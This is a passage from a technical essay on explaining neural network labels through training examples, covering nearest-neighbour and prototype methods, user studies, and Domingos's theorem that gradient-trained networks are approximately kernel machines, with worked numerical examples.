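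Yeh and colleagues found the negative terms especially useful. When a network labelled an antelope as a deer, the training images that most lowered the "antelope" score contained antelopes alongside other animals, but were labelled as the other animals. A list of the most similar deer images would not have shown this problem with the data.

Most existing networks were not trained in exactly this way, so Yeh and colleagues refit a network's last layer with the penalty to reproduce the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, refitting took under a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the old ones. The split still covers only the last layer and takes the embedding as given, whereas Domingos's result covers training in every layer.

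### Replacing the last layer with a vote

A more drastic approach is to remove the last layer and choose the label by a vote among the nearest training images. The neighbours then determine the output, as in an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, but the comparison uses embeddings instead of pixels.

Lee, Clarke and colleagues, in *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, tried this at NASA on a network that helps a drone follow a forest trail. The network classifies each photograph by whether the drone is pointing left, right or straight along the trail. It was correct on 89.1% of 5,184 test images with its ordinary last layer, and on 89.8% with a vote among the three nearest neighbours. Dong and colleagues also got accuracy close to the original network's on three standard image collections when they chose a suitable layer. On CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 worked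 well but layer 15 did much worse. The number of neighbours made less difference than the choice of layer.

The vote and the network can have similar accuracy but give different labels. Lee and colleagues' two figures allow for disagreement on anywhere from 0.7% to 21.1% of the images, depending on how far the errors overlap. Neither paper reports how often the labels matched, which someone would need to know before using the neighbours to explain the original network. Deploying the vote itself avoids this problem, but the embedding remains just as hard to understand.

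A unanimous vote is not a reliable sign of a correct label either. All three neighbours agreed in 92% of Lee and colleagues' correct cases, but also in about half of the errors (261 of 531).

The neighbours were more useful for finding faults in the experiment. The network's accuracy was nearly perfect at first, but the researchers saw that almost every test image had a nearly identical neighbour in the training set. The photographs were video frames, and a random split had divided adjacent frames between the training and test sets. The researchers then left a gap of at least 16 frames between training and test images. The neighbours also showed that the network treated some paths as similar to rock walls, apparently because of their colour and texture, which could be a serious mistake for a drone.

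### Three tests of similarity measures

Because there are many possible spaces and similarity measures, Hanawa and colleagues devised minimal tests that any reasonable choice should pass. They used two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets, with both linear models and deep networks. For each test they trained a model ten times and sampled 500 test inputs each time.

The model randomisation test ranks all the training examples by similarity to an input, once with the trained model and once with a model whose weights are random. The two rankings should have little correlation, since an explanation of a model ought to depend on the model. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example should have the label that the model predicted. Otherwise, the explanation could justify the label "cat" by the input's similarity to a picture of a dog.

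The identical subclass test is harder. The researchers randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a model to tell only those two apart. If cats and frogs are both in class A, the top-ranked example for a picture of a cat should still be a cat. The test uses only inputs the model labels correctly.

| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
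| Distance, raw input | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance, last layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Distance, all layers | Failed | 84.8% | 69.1% |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, raw input | Failed | 33.6% | 34.6% |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Dot product, all layers | Failed | 63.0% | 48.8% |
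| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence function | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Similarity measures on the raw input, such as pixels, always fail the randomisation test because they don't use the model, so they give the same ranking whatever its weights are. The other measures that failed depended on the model in some datasets, but in others the rankings from the trained and randomised models had a correlation above 0.7.

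The influence function, which estimates how retraining without an example would change the loss, does badly on the other two tests, as do the Fisher kernel and the plain dot products. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to the norms (lengths) of the lists being compared. A dot product equals the cosine times both norms, so a training example with a very large norm can outrank much better matches. Suppose the miniature training set also contained a husky in deep snow at (5, −1). Its cosine with the new image would be only 0.55, compared with 0.95 for either wolf, but its dot product would be 4, compared with 3 for either wolf.

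In the experiments, a few training images with very large norms ranked highest for many different inputs, regardless of class. Gradient norms tend to be large for examples the model fits badly, so these are often odd images. Cosine similarity removes the effect of the norms by dividing by them.

The 99.6% for the cosine of gradients is less impressive than it looks, because this measure uses the labels directly. For a linear model, it is the product of two cosines, one between the inputs and one between their errors. An example's error is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The cosine of the errors is never negative when the labels match and can be negative when they differ. Last-layer cosine does not use the labels directly. The subclass test is fairer in this respect, because the errors alone did no better than chance on it. On that test, the cosine of gradients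 leads the all-layer cosine by only 1.5 points.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients for similarity-based explanations, which is reasonable if the aim is to show people examples that make sense to them. However, their class and subclass tests measure plausibility, and only the randomisation test, which is easy to pass, concerns faithfulness. A training example with a different label can strongly affect an output, as husky D did in the miniature example, so a low score on the class test doesn't show that the estimates from influence functions are wrong.

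### Networks that compare patches with prototypes

Retrieving whole images does not show which part of each image made it similar. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of images and computes its label from those comparisons. They argue that post-hoc methods do not show how a network reaches a decision, while ProtoPNet's explanations are part of how it computes the label.

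Their main example identifies 200 species of bird. Convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with its own list of numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes per species, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype p it finds the closest position z in the grid and calculates a similarity score:

s = max over z of log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

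where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A weighted sum of all the scores gives each species its logit. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

Training has three stages. Gradient descent first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, with extra terms in the loss that pull each image towards prototypes of its own species and away from those of other species. The training program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so every prototype can be shown as part of a real photograph. Finally, it refits the last layer. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes.

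This method is weak because the network compares lists of numbers, while people compare pictures. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that a network can give a high similarity score to parts of images that look different to people, and a low score to parts that look alike. They added noise to photographs of birds, too faint for people to notice. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's belly, with a higher score than it had given the head, and the network still identified the species correctly.

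Someone has to craft that noise deliberately, so their other experiment matters more in practice. They saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The network found strong matches in sensible places when given a compressed test photograph, but its scores were much lower for the uncompressed version, which looks almost the same to a person. It had learned to use compression as a shortcut, and the explanation would not have revealed this, because it showed only similar parts of two birds, such as their wings.

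Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not dispute that prototypes are useful. They found that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but reduces accuracy somewhat. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on such networks, describes several attempts to make the prototypes clearer. Some show many patches for each prototype so that people can look for what the patches have in common, and one separates colour from other properties. These help, but people still have to guess which property matters, and the review treats the gap between human and computed similarity as unsolved.

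Another reply is that visible prototypes at least let people find and remove bad ones. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) planted distracting patches in the bird photographs and trained a ProtoPNet that overfitted to them. Of the network's 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed the planted patches, and users could try to remove them. This works when people can see the shortcut in a prototype, but it would not have worked for JPEG compression.

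Removing bad prototypes automatically has been harder. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reports that pruning could not consistently remove ProtoPNet's background prototypes, and that most of its prototypes captured low-level image characteristics instead of parts of objects. Newer designs may do better. *Tell me why* (2025) builds prototypes on a large pretrained vision model. People looked at 50 sample images for each prototype and found that, on average, 86% fitted a single category. This shows that the prototypes are consistent, but the network may still be responding to something other than the named category.

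### Whether similar examples help people

In experiments, participants usually either judge whether a label is correct or predict what label the model will give.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared neighbours with heat maps on the first task. They asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject a network's labels for everyday pictures from ImageNet or for pictures of dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map or the three nearest training images with the predicted label.

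| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy, everyday pictures | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday pictures, people did significantly better with neighbours than with Grad-CAM. They did about as well with Grad-CAM as with a map of the most noticeable object, which a separate program produced without any information about the classifier. This suggests that the information about the classifier in Grad-CAM's heat map was of little use for the task.

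On dog breeds, people did significantly worse when shown neighbours than when shown only the network's confidence. One likely reason is that all three neighbours came from the predicted breed. If the network mistakes a malamute for a husky, people see the three huskies in the training set that most resemble the malamute, and the mistake will look sensible to anyone who doesn't know the breeds. The images were also unusually difficult. The network mislabelled about two-thirds of the images in the researchers' pool, including some that the researchers had altered to fool it, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use.

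Ford and Keane asked 98 people to judge labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Half the labels were wrong. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours and the other saw typical examples of the predicted digit. The typical examples were further from the new image on average (6.87 against 4.92), but people who saw them judged 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 65% for the other group, and took about three seconds less per image. They were better at spotting errors and no more suspicious of correct labels.

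The less similar examples were more helpful. The formula that ranks them compares each candidate with a median image of the digit and does not include the new image. These examples show people what the digit normally looks like, which helps them check a label but does not explain why the network gave it. The study had no group without examples, so we can't tell whether ordinary neighbours were better than no examples.

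In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each picture as related to baseball. After a first round of 20 pictures without neighbours, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, whatever their class. In the final round, this group predicted 14.3 of 20 labels correctly, and the group without neighbours predicted 12.8. The difference is statistically clear, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures, so anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored 14.

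Participants also classified each picture themselves, and seeing the neighbours made them less accurate. The group that saw neighbours classified 98.9% of the pictures correctly in the first round but 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group stayed at about 98%. The researchers had deliberately chosen many pictures whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller with ordinary pictures. Still, a few misleading neighbours were enough to change some people's minds, even though these were easy judgements about baseball.

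Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, found a smaller effect of this kind. They showed 163 people wrong labels, each with one similar training image, sometimes with boxes around the matching parts. For a few ambiguous pictures, the boxes raised the average rating of the wrong label from 2.83 to 3.04 on a five-point scale of correctness. One picture showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". It is reasonable to rate that label as less wrong once the box shows that the network was responding to the lemons. But the researchers chose these pictures after seeing the results, and the effect appeared in only one of two sets, so the evidence is weak.

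A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, reports the same risk more broadly, finding that explanations by example often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which two groups of 25 people watched a program drive a simulated car. The group shown prototypical situations anticipated the program's failures better than the group shown no explanation, and did not report more confidence overall.

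## The result that a trained network is a weighted sum over its training examples

Explanations by similar training images are uncertain partly because someone has to choose the space and the measure that define "similar". In Domingos's approximate sum over the training images, gradient descent determines both. Two images count as similar if the network's gradients at them were alike during training. He concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, an older type of model that compares each new input with stored examples.

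### Kernel machines

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that returns a number for how similar two inputs are. It must equal the dot product of two lists of numbers, φ(x) and φ(x′), for some function φ that turns inputs into lists. The lists can be infinitely long, because a program can compute the kernel without writing them out. The simplest kernel is the dot product of the inputs themselves. The Gaussian kernel, another common choice, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

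A kernel machine computes its output for a new input x as

z = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where xᵢ is a training example, aᵢ is its weight and b is an offset. Usually an engineer picks the kernel in advance, and training sets only the weights and the offset. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, make it part of the definition that neither aᵢ nor b depends on x.

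With a Gaussian kernel, "it is like these examples" is a fair description of how a kernel machine works, because the training examples closest to x supply nearly all of the sum. If neural networks worked the same way, the claim that resemblance explains their labels would be much stronger.

### The proof

Let z be the network's output for a new image x, and zᵢ its output for training image xᵢ. Lᵢ is the loss on that training image, and L is the sum of the losses. A step of gradient descent with learning rate ε changes each weight wⱼ by −ε ∂L/∂wⱼ. Domingos lets ε shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth curve, known as gradient flow:

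dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ

Here t is training time, which is the number of steps multiplied by ε.

As the weights move, the output for the new image also moves, even though the image plays no part in training. By the chain rule, the rate of change is the sensitivity of the output to each weight times the speed of that weight, added up over all the weights:

dz/dt = Σⱼ (∂z/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt) = −Σⱼ (∂z/∂wⱼ)(∂L/∂wⱼ)

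Each Lᵢ depends on the weights only through the output zᵢ, so the chain rule applies again:

∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ)(∂zᵢ/∂wⱼ)

Putting this into the previous line gives a sum over weights, each term of which is a sum over training images. The order of adding makes no difference, so the sum over images can go on the outside:

dz/dt = −Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) × Σⱼ (∂z/∂wⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂wⱼ)

The inner sum is the dot product of two gradients, one for the new image and one for training image i. It is large and positive when a small change to the weights would push both outputs strongly in the same direction. This is the tangent kernel, Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where the t is a reminder that it depends on the weights at that moment. Adding up the changes from the start of training to the end gives

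z = z₀ − Σᵢ ∫ (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where z₀ is the output of the untrained network. All that remains is to make this look like a kernel machine. The path kernel is the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training:

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel gives

z = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

with b = z₀ and

aᵢ = −∫ (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

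The weight aᵢ is therefore an average of −∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ over training, weighted toward the moments when the two images had the most similar gradients. An image that the network keeps getting wrong has a larger weight than one it soon gets right.

### The miniature example

In the miniature network, the gradient of an image's output with respect to the weights is the image's pair of numbers. The tangent kernel is therefore the dot product of two images' pairs, and it doesn't change during training. Both weights start at zero, so the offset is zero and every −∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ starts at ½ times the label. For each training image, a first step of size 0.4 therefore adds 0.2 times that image's label times the dot product to the output.

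| Training image | Label | Dot product with (1, 1) | Added by the first step | Added by a second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | +1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Wolf B | +1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Husky C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky D | −1 | −2 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | | 1.6 | 0.28 |

The first step adds exactly 1.6, the logit from the original calculation. A quarter of that comes from husky D, which raised the score for "wolf" by being unlike the new image: its label and its dot product are both negative, so their product is positive. Someone told only that the image resembles training images of wolves would not expect a husky among the causes. Husky C has the same muzzle number as the new image but adds nothing, because the difference in snow cancels the match.

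If training continues for a second step, wolf B adds twice as much as wolf A. Representer points gave the same ratio, but they are calculated from the last layer of a finished network, not from the course of training.

### What Domingos concludes

Domingos thinks the theorem makes deep networks much easier to interpret. People who explained labels by similar examples compared images in pixel space or some other simple space. The path kernel specifies which space to use and how the comparison produces the output. Inputs that look very different can be close in this space. His example is a sine wave, whose peaks may be any distance apart but all have similar gradients.

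He also uses the theorem to explain two familiar facts about networks. They sometimes reproduce whole training examples, as one would expect if their weights were a blend of those examples. Models with a fixed kernel can literally store data, and *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes an attack that recovers training examples using only such a model's outputs on inputs the attacker supplies. Networks also often fail on inputs far from the training data, as kernel methods are known to do when inputs have many dimensions.

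The theorem also leads Domingos to doubt representation learning, the discovery of new ways to describe data. In his view, a network's features are the gradients of a function that engineers fixed when they chose the architecture, and gradient descent only selects from these features.

### Weights that depend on the new image

In his first remark after the proof, Domingos concedes that the weights aᵢ and the offset b depend on x, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. This concession is serious because, if b could be any function of x, every function could be written as Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b by setting the weights to zero and letting b equal the function. He replies that the weights still play much the same role as in other kernel machines and that the offset is only the untrained network.

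A small change to the miniature network shows how the weights come to depend on x. Suppose each number passes through two weights in a row, so that

z = u₁v₁ × snow + u₂v₂ × muzzle

Both u weights start at 1 and both v weights at 0. The first step of size 0.4 changes v₁ to 1.2 and v₂ to 0.4 and leaves the u weights alone. The network now gives the same output as the simpler one for every image, but its tangent kernel is different:

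Kₜ(x, x′) = (u₁² + v₁²) × snow × snow′ + (u₂² + v₂²) × muzzle × muzzle′

The step raises the multiplier for snow from 1 to 2.44 and the multiplier for the muzzle from 1 to 1.16. Before the step, wolves A and B were equally similar to the new image, each with a kernel value of 3. Now wolf A's value is 6.04 and wolf B's is 4.76. After a second step, wolf A's weight is 0.19 for a new image with snow and no muzzle, (1, 0), and 0.26 for one with a muzzle and no snow, (0, 1), whereas an ordinary kernel machine would use the same weight for both.

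The division in the last line of the proof can also fail. If the gradients for a training image and the image being classified point the same way early in training and opposite ways later, the path kernel between the two images can be zero even though the training image affected the output. The training image's contribution then can't be written as a weight times the path kernel, because that product is zero for any weight.

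Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, avoid both problems by stopping the derivation just before the division. At each moment in training, the slopes ∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ do not depend on the new image, so the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network is then the untrained network plus a long series of kernel machines, each with its own kernel, which is less elegant than a single kernel machine but easier to defend.

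### Steps of finite size

Gradient flow is an idealisation that treats training steps as infinitely small. In practice, learning rates are typically between 0.00001 and 0.1, according to Courtois and colleagues. They replace the integral with a sum over the actual steps and show that the error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes. For a fixed amount of training time, halving the step size roughly halves the maximum error. In a linear model the error is zero, which is why the miniature example is exact.

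The network with two weights in a row is not linear in its weights. The formula predicts that its second step will add 0.69 to the new image's logit, but the step adds 0.78. These differ because the weights u and v change together, while the formula uses the gradients from the start of the step. A step of 0.4 is unusually large, so the error here is larger than most.

Most training also uses small random batches, often with momentum, which carries part of each earlier step over into the next, or Adam, which combines momentum with a separate step size for every weight. Domingos expected a similar theorem to hold for such methods but did not prove it. Guo, He and Morel (2026) proved one for random batches, momentum, Adam and a related method, RMSprop, in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*. With momentum, a training image's past influence fades exponentially.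 With Adam and RMSprop, directions in which the gradients have been large or erratic count for less in the kernel.

Their result concerns the average output over all the random batches that training might have drawn, so a particular network's output can differ from that average. The result also requires smooth functions, which rules out ReLU except in stretches of training where no unit switches on or off. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), by the same three researchers, adds a correction for finite steps, based on the curvature of the loss. For ordinary gradient descent, this leaves an error proportional to the square of the step size.

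### An exact version

Bell and colleagues remove the error. During one step, the weights move in a straight line, in a direction that depends only on the training images' gradients at the start of the step. The new image's gradient changes along the line. They therefore hold the training gradients fixed and average the new image's gradient over the line, which gives the exact change in output by basic calculus. In the two-weight example, this recovers the full 0.78. The method also works with random batches and varying step sizes.

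One drawback is that the kernel treats training images differently from new ones, so a picture used as both has two different lists of gradients. Another is that the untrained network must give the same output for every input, because otherwise the offset depends on x. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting all the weights in the last layer to zero before training.

These conditions give one kernel machine per training step. To merge them into a single machine with fixed weights, the slope of the loss must stay constant during training. Bell and colleagues achieve this by treating the softmax and its logarithm as part of the network instead of the loss. The loss is then minus the output for the correct label, so its slope is always −1 for that label and 0 for the others. This is valid, but it moves information from the weights into the kernel. The network's error on a training image now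 affects that image's similarity to everything else instead of its weight. The researchers acknowledge that nearly all the information the network uses is now in the kernel.

In a test on a small ReLU network that sorted points in 100 dimensions into three clusters, the kernel machine's outputs matched the network's to within rounding error on 100 test points. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the new image's gradient at only one point per step, as in the earlier approximation, gave a poor match, while averaging over 200 points gave a close one. This is evidence, at least for that network, against Domingos's view that the smooth curve is generally a good approximation. The calculation requires a saved copy of the network from every training step and a gradient for every training image at each step, which would take an extremely large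 amount of storage and computation for a large model.

In the three-cluster experiment, the kernel's values rose in most directions as points moved further from the training data, whereas a Gaussian kernel's would fall. The estimated uncertainty fell too, so the network was highly confident about points that were nothing like its training examples. The miniature network shows how this can happen. For an image at (10, 10), far beyond any training image, every dot product is ten times as large as for (1, 1). The contributions are 6, 6, 0 and 4, the logit is 16, and the probability of "wolf" is about 0.9999999. A Gaussian kernel would be close to zero for all four training images, leaving only the offset. Gradients in ReLU networks also tend to grow as an input moves away in a fixed direction, which is probably a large part of why the kernel's values rose in the experiment.

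This weakens the everyday reading of the theorem, because two inputs can have a high path kernel value without being close together, and a network can label an input confidently without having seen anything similar. It also undermines Domingos's explanation of why networks fail far from their training data, because that explanation relies on kernels that respond mainly to nearby examples.

In a later thesis, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) developed this work into a theory that represents networks with bilinear maps. These functions are linear in each of their two inputs but, unlike kernels, need not be symmetric.

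### Fixed kernels and changing kernels

Whether networks learn new representations depends largely on how much the tangent kernel changes. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that it hardly changes in extremely wide networks with a suitable starting scale, because each of the many weights needs to move only a tiny amount to fit the training data. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed, and training a network amounts to fitting a kernel machine. This kernel is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, and researchers often call this kind of training "lazy".

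The choice of architecture fixes the features in the NTK, and the data have no effect on them, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out. Domingos's description of gradient descent as selecting from ready-made features fits this case well. It fits less well when the kernel changes in response to the data, which is how *A ZeNN architecture to avoid the Gaussian trap* (2025) describes feature learning.

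The scale of the starting weights can decide which kind of training takes place, according to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026). In the two-weight network, if both u weights start at 10 instead of 1, a step of size 0.004 changes the v weights to only 0.12 and 0.04. The network gives the same output as before for every image, but the multipliers in its kernel are 100.01 for snow and 100.00 for the muzzle, so the two features still count almost equally. In the version that started at 1, snow counted more than twice as much as the muzzle. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every image even though their kernels measure the similarity between images differently.

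Experiments on ordinary networks show that the kernel changes a lot during training. Guo and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compared the gradients of 100 images from each dataset, ten per class. Before training, the similarities within classes overlapped with those between classes. Afterwards, gradients were very similar for images of the same class, while those for images of different classes were almost unrelated. In a simpler task, they trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a disc inside it. The 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance came from both classes, but after training most of the 100 nearest by gradient had the same label.

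This makes the kernel better at predicting the label but worse at explaining it. If a network has learned to give all wolves similar gradients, saying that an image has similar gradients to the wolves is partly another way of saying that the network treats it as a wolf. The interesting question is how the network came to group those images together, which the kernel's value does not show.

Several comparisons suggest that the kernel's changes during training improve performance. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) measures the gap in test error between a network and its own fixed neural tangent kernel (NTK). On artificial tasks, such as functions that depend on a few directions in the input, the fixed kernel did much worse than the network after about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, their errors stayed close until about 10,000.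 For some families of functions, the number of examples a fixed kernel needs grows exponentially, while a network needs far fewer. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) also attributes the often poor results of infinite-width kernels to their fixed features.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) also tested the match between networks and the NTK, by adding a layer to a network and updating the NTK accordingly. The network's error and the NTK's error did not change in the same way. A kernel that does not model training at all had almost the same error as the NTK, so it is doubtful that the NTK captures much of what training does.

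The contrast between lazy training and feature learning may be overstated, though. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the last hidden layer changes considerably even in networks with far more weights than their data require, and recommends keeping the NTK as a baseline. The kernel may also stabilize partway through training. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which the kernel changed a great deal at first and very little afterwards.

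There is now some theory of what changing features make possible. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers labels that form a hierarchy, where the lowest labels are simple functions of the input and each higher label is a simple function of the labels below it. In vision, the levels might run from a red pixel to a curved line to a leaf. Daniely proved that gradient descent can learn such labels efficiently in residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, by building complicated features out of simpler ones it has already learned. This works without any information about which label belongs to which level. However, the proof applies to networks trained one layer at a time, while most networks have all their layers trained together. It also assumes that every training image comes with all of its labels, such as both "dog" and "animal",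 which Daniely admits is unusual in practice.

Domingos's theorem is compatible with all of this because the path kernel includes every change in the tangent kernel. For the same reason, the theorem cannot support his doubts about representation learning. Engineers do choose the form of the network's function in advance, as he says, but the gradients that matter are those at the weights the network reaches, and the training data determine those weights. "Selecting" from such a huge range of features could include anything that other researchers mean by learning a representation.

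### Tasks with a known rule

Courtois and colleagues asked whether gradient descent can find a correct general rule when the architecture allows one. In one simple task, 1,024 training points came either from a circle of radius 1 or from a disc of radius 0.5 inside it. A small network classified all of them correctly and put its boundary at a radius of about 0.75, halfway between the disc's edge and the circle. The training points most similar to a given point under the tangent kernel were much like its ordinary nearest neighbours, so the kernel showed clearly what the network was doing in this task.

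In another task, the network was given rows of 64 positions, two of them marked, and had to decide whether the central position lay between the marks. Ordinary nearest neighbours do not help with this task, because rows at the same distance from a given row can have different labels. The network gave the right answer for all 2,016 possible rows, although its 1,024 training examples covered at most about half of them. Under the kernel, the rows most similar to a given row were those that shared exactly one mark with it. Beyond that, the researchers found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes.

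The hardest task was to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple solution is to move along each row of pixels and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline. Courtois and colleagues trained a standard image network on 10,000 shapes, and its filled-in areas overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8%. On a much more intricate shape, the overlap fell to 51%, so the network had not learned this rule.

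They then built a network for single rows of 128 positions that could carry out the rule exactly with the right weights. When its layers were wide enough, training found those weights. After training on rows with 10 marks, the network had an error of about 0.0000001 on rows with 20. Slightly different designs never learned the rule, and a much larger one learned an approximation with an error of about 0.001 on rows with 10 marks and 0.01 on rows with 20.

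Courtois and colleagues take these results as support for Domingos's interpretation and write that "a network only learns based on similarity". The failures show that training often fails to find a rule that the architecture could express, but the successes count against the general claim. The network for two marks was trained by plain gradient descent on all its examples at once, the setting the theorem describes, and it still answered correctly for every possible row.

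### Why the sum does not show that a network looks things up

The formula applies to any model trained by gradient descent, whatever the model has learned to compute. Guo and colleagues state it for networks of every architecture and for older methods such as support vector machines. It holds for a network that has learned the inside-outside rule, for one that has only approximated that rule and for one that has memorised its training set. It also holds for networks that learn modular addition, whose internal procedure researchers have worked out. Because the formula holds in all these cases, it cannot be evidence for which one describes a given network.

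For example, a model with a single weight w outputs w times its input. The weight starts at zero, and there are two training examples, input 1 with answer 2 and input 2 with answer 4. Under gradient flow with squared error, w rises to 2, and the second example contributes four times as much to the rise as the first. For the input 1,000, the output is 2,000, of which 400 comes from the first example and 1,600 from the second. The sum is exact, even though neither training input is near 1,000 and neither answer is near 2,000. Saying that the model doubles its input explains the output much better than listing the two contributions.

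Guo and colleagues defend a version of the look-up view, in which training stores information from the examples in the weights and each prediction retrieves it by similarity. This is reasonable if "retrieve" means only that the output depends on how the examples changed the weights. But in that sense the doubling model also retrieves its answer from memory, so the word no longer distinguishes looking up an answer from working it out.

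The theorem can help show what a network could not have learned from its training set. If the gradient at a new image stays at right angles to the gradients at all the training images throughout training, then under gradient flow the network's output for that image can't change. For example, if a third number measured an animal's tail length and was zero in every training image, its weight would stay at its starting value. Guo and colleagues use the same idea to explain errors on new data, and prove under certain assumptions that the errors left after training lie almost entirely in directions that the kernel cannot reach.

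The contributions also depend on how the network was trained, so they can't be determined from the finished network alone. If the miniature network trains on its four images, the sum for the new image has four terms, but if it reaches the same weights by training only on the wolf at (6, 2), that wolf contributes the whole 1.6. The network behaves the same way in both cases, so its behaviour can't show which sum is right. Even with a full record of training, wolf A's contribution is what it added while the other images were also changing the weights. After more than one step, this can differ from the amount that retraining without wolf A would remove.

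## Testing whether the named examples caused the label

If someone claims that a network labelled a photograph "wolf" because of certain training images, there is a direct way to check. Remove those images, train the network again in the same way, and see how the output for the photograph changes. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, treat this change as the natural ground truth for any method that names influential examples. For a set S of training images and an output f, such as a logit or a loss, the retraining effect is

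effect of removing S = f(trained without S) − f(trained on everything)

Unlike a training image's contribution to the weighted sum, the retraining effect includes what the other images do in its absence.

### Removing husky D

In the miniature example, one training step of size 0.4 gives the new image at (1, 1) a logit of 1.6, of which husky D contributes 0.4. Without husky D, the same step gives weights of (0.8, 0.4) and a logit of 1.2. The logit falls by exactly D's contribution because every image's contribution to the first step is computed from the same starting weights, so removing D doesn't change the others.

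In the second step, each image adds 0.4 × (1 − p) × its label × its dot product with the new image, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's correct label before this step. The lower that probability, the larger the image's contribution.

| Training image | 1 − p, with D present | Added by second step | 1 − p, with D removed | Added by second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.119 | 0.14 |
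| Wolf B | 0.119 | 0.14 | 0.168 | 0.20 |
| Husky C | 0.310 | 0 | 0.401 | 0 |
| Husky D | 0.083 | 0.07 | | |
| Sum | | 0.28 | | 0.34 |

With D, the logit ends at 1.6 + 0.28 = 1.88, of which D contributes 0.4 + 0.07 = 0.47. Without D, it ends at 1.2 + 0.34 = 1.54. Removing D therefore lowers the logit by only 0.34, because the two wolves make up for the other 0.13.

The same calculation for the other images gives these results after two steps:

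| Training image | Contribution | Fall in logit when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | 0.67 | 0.47 |
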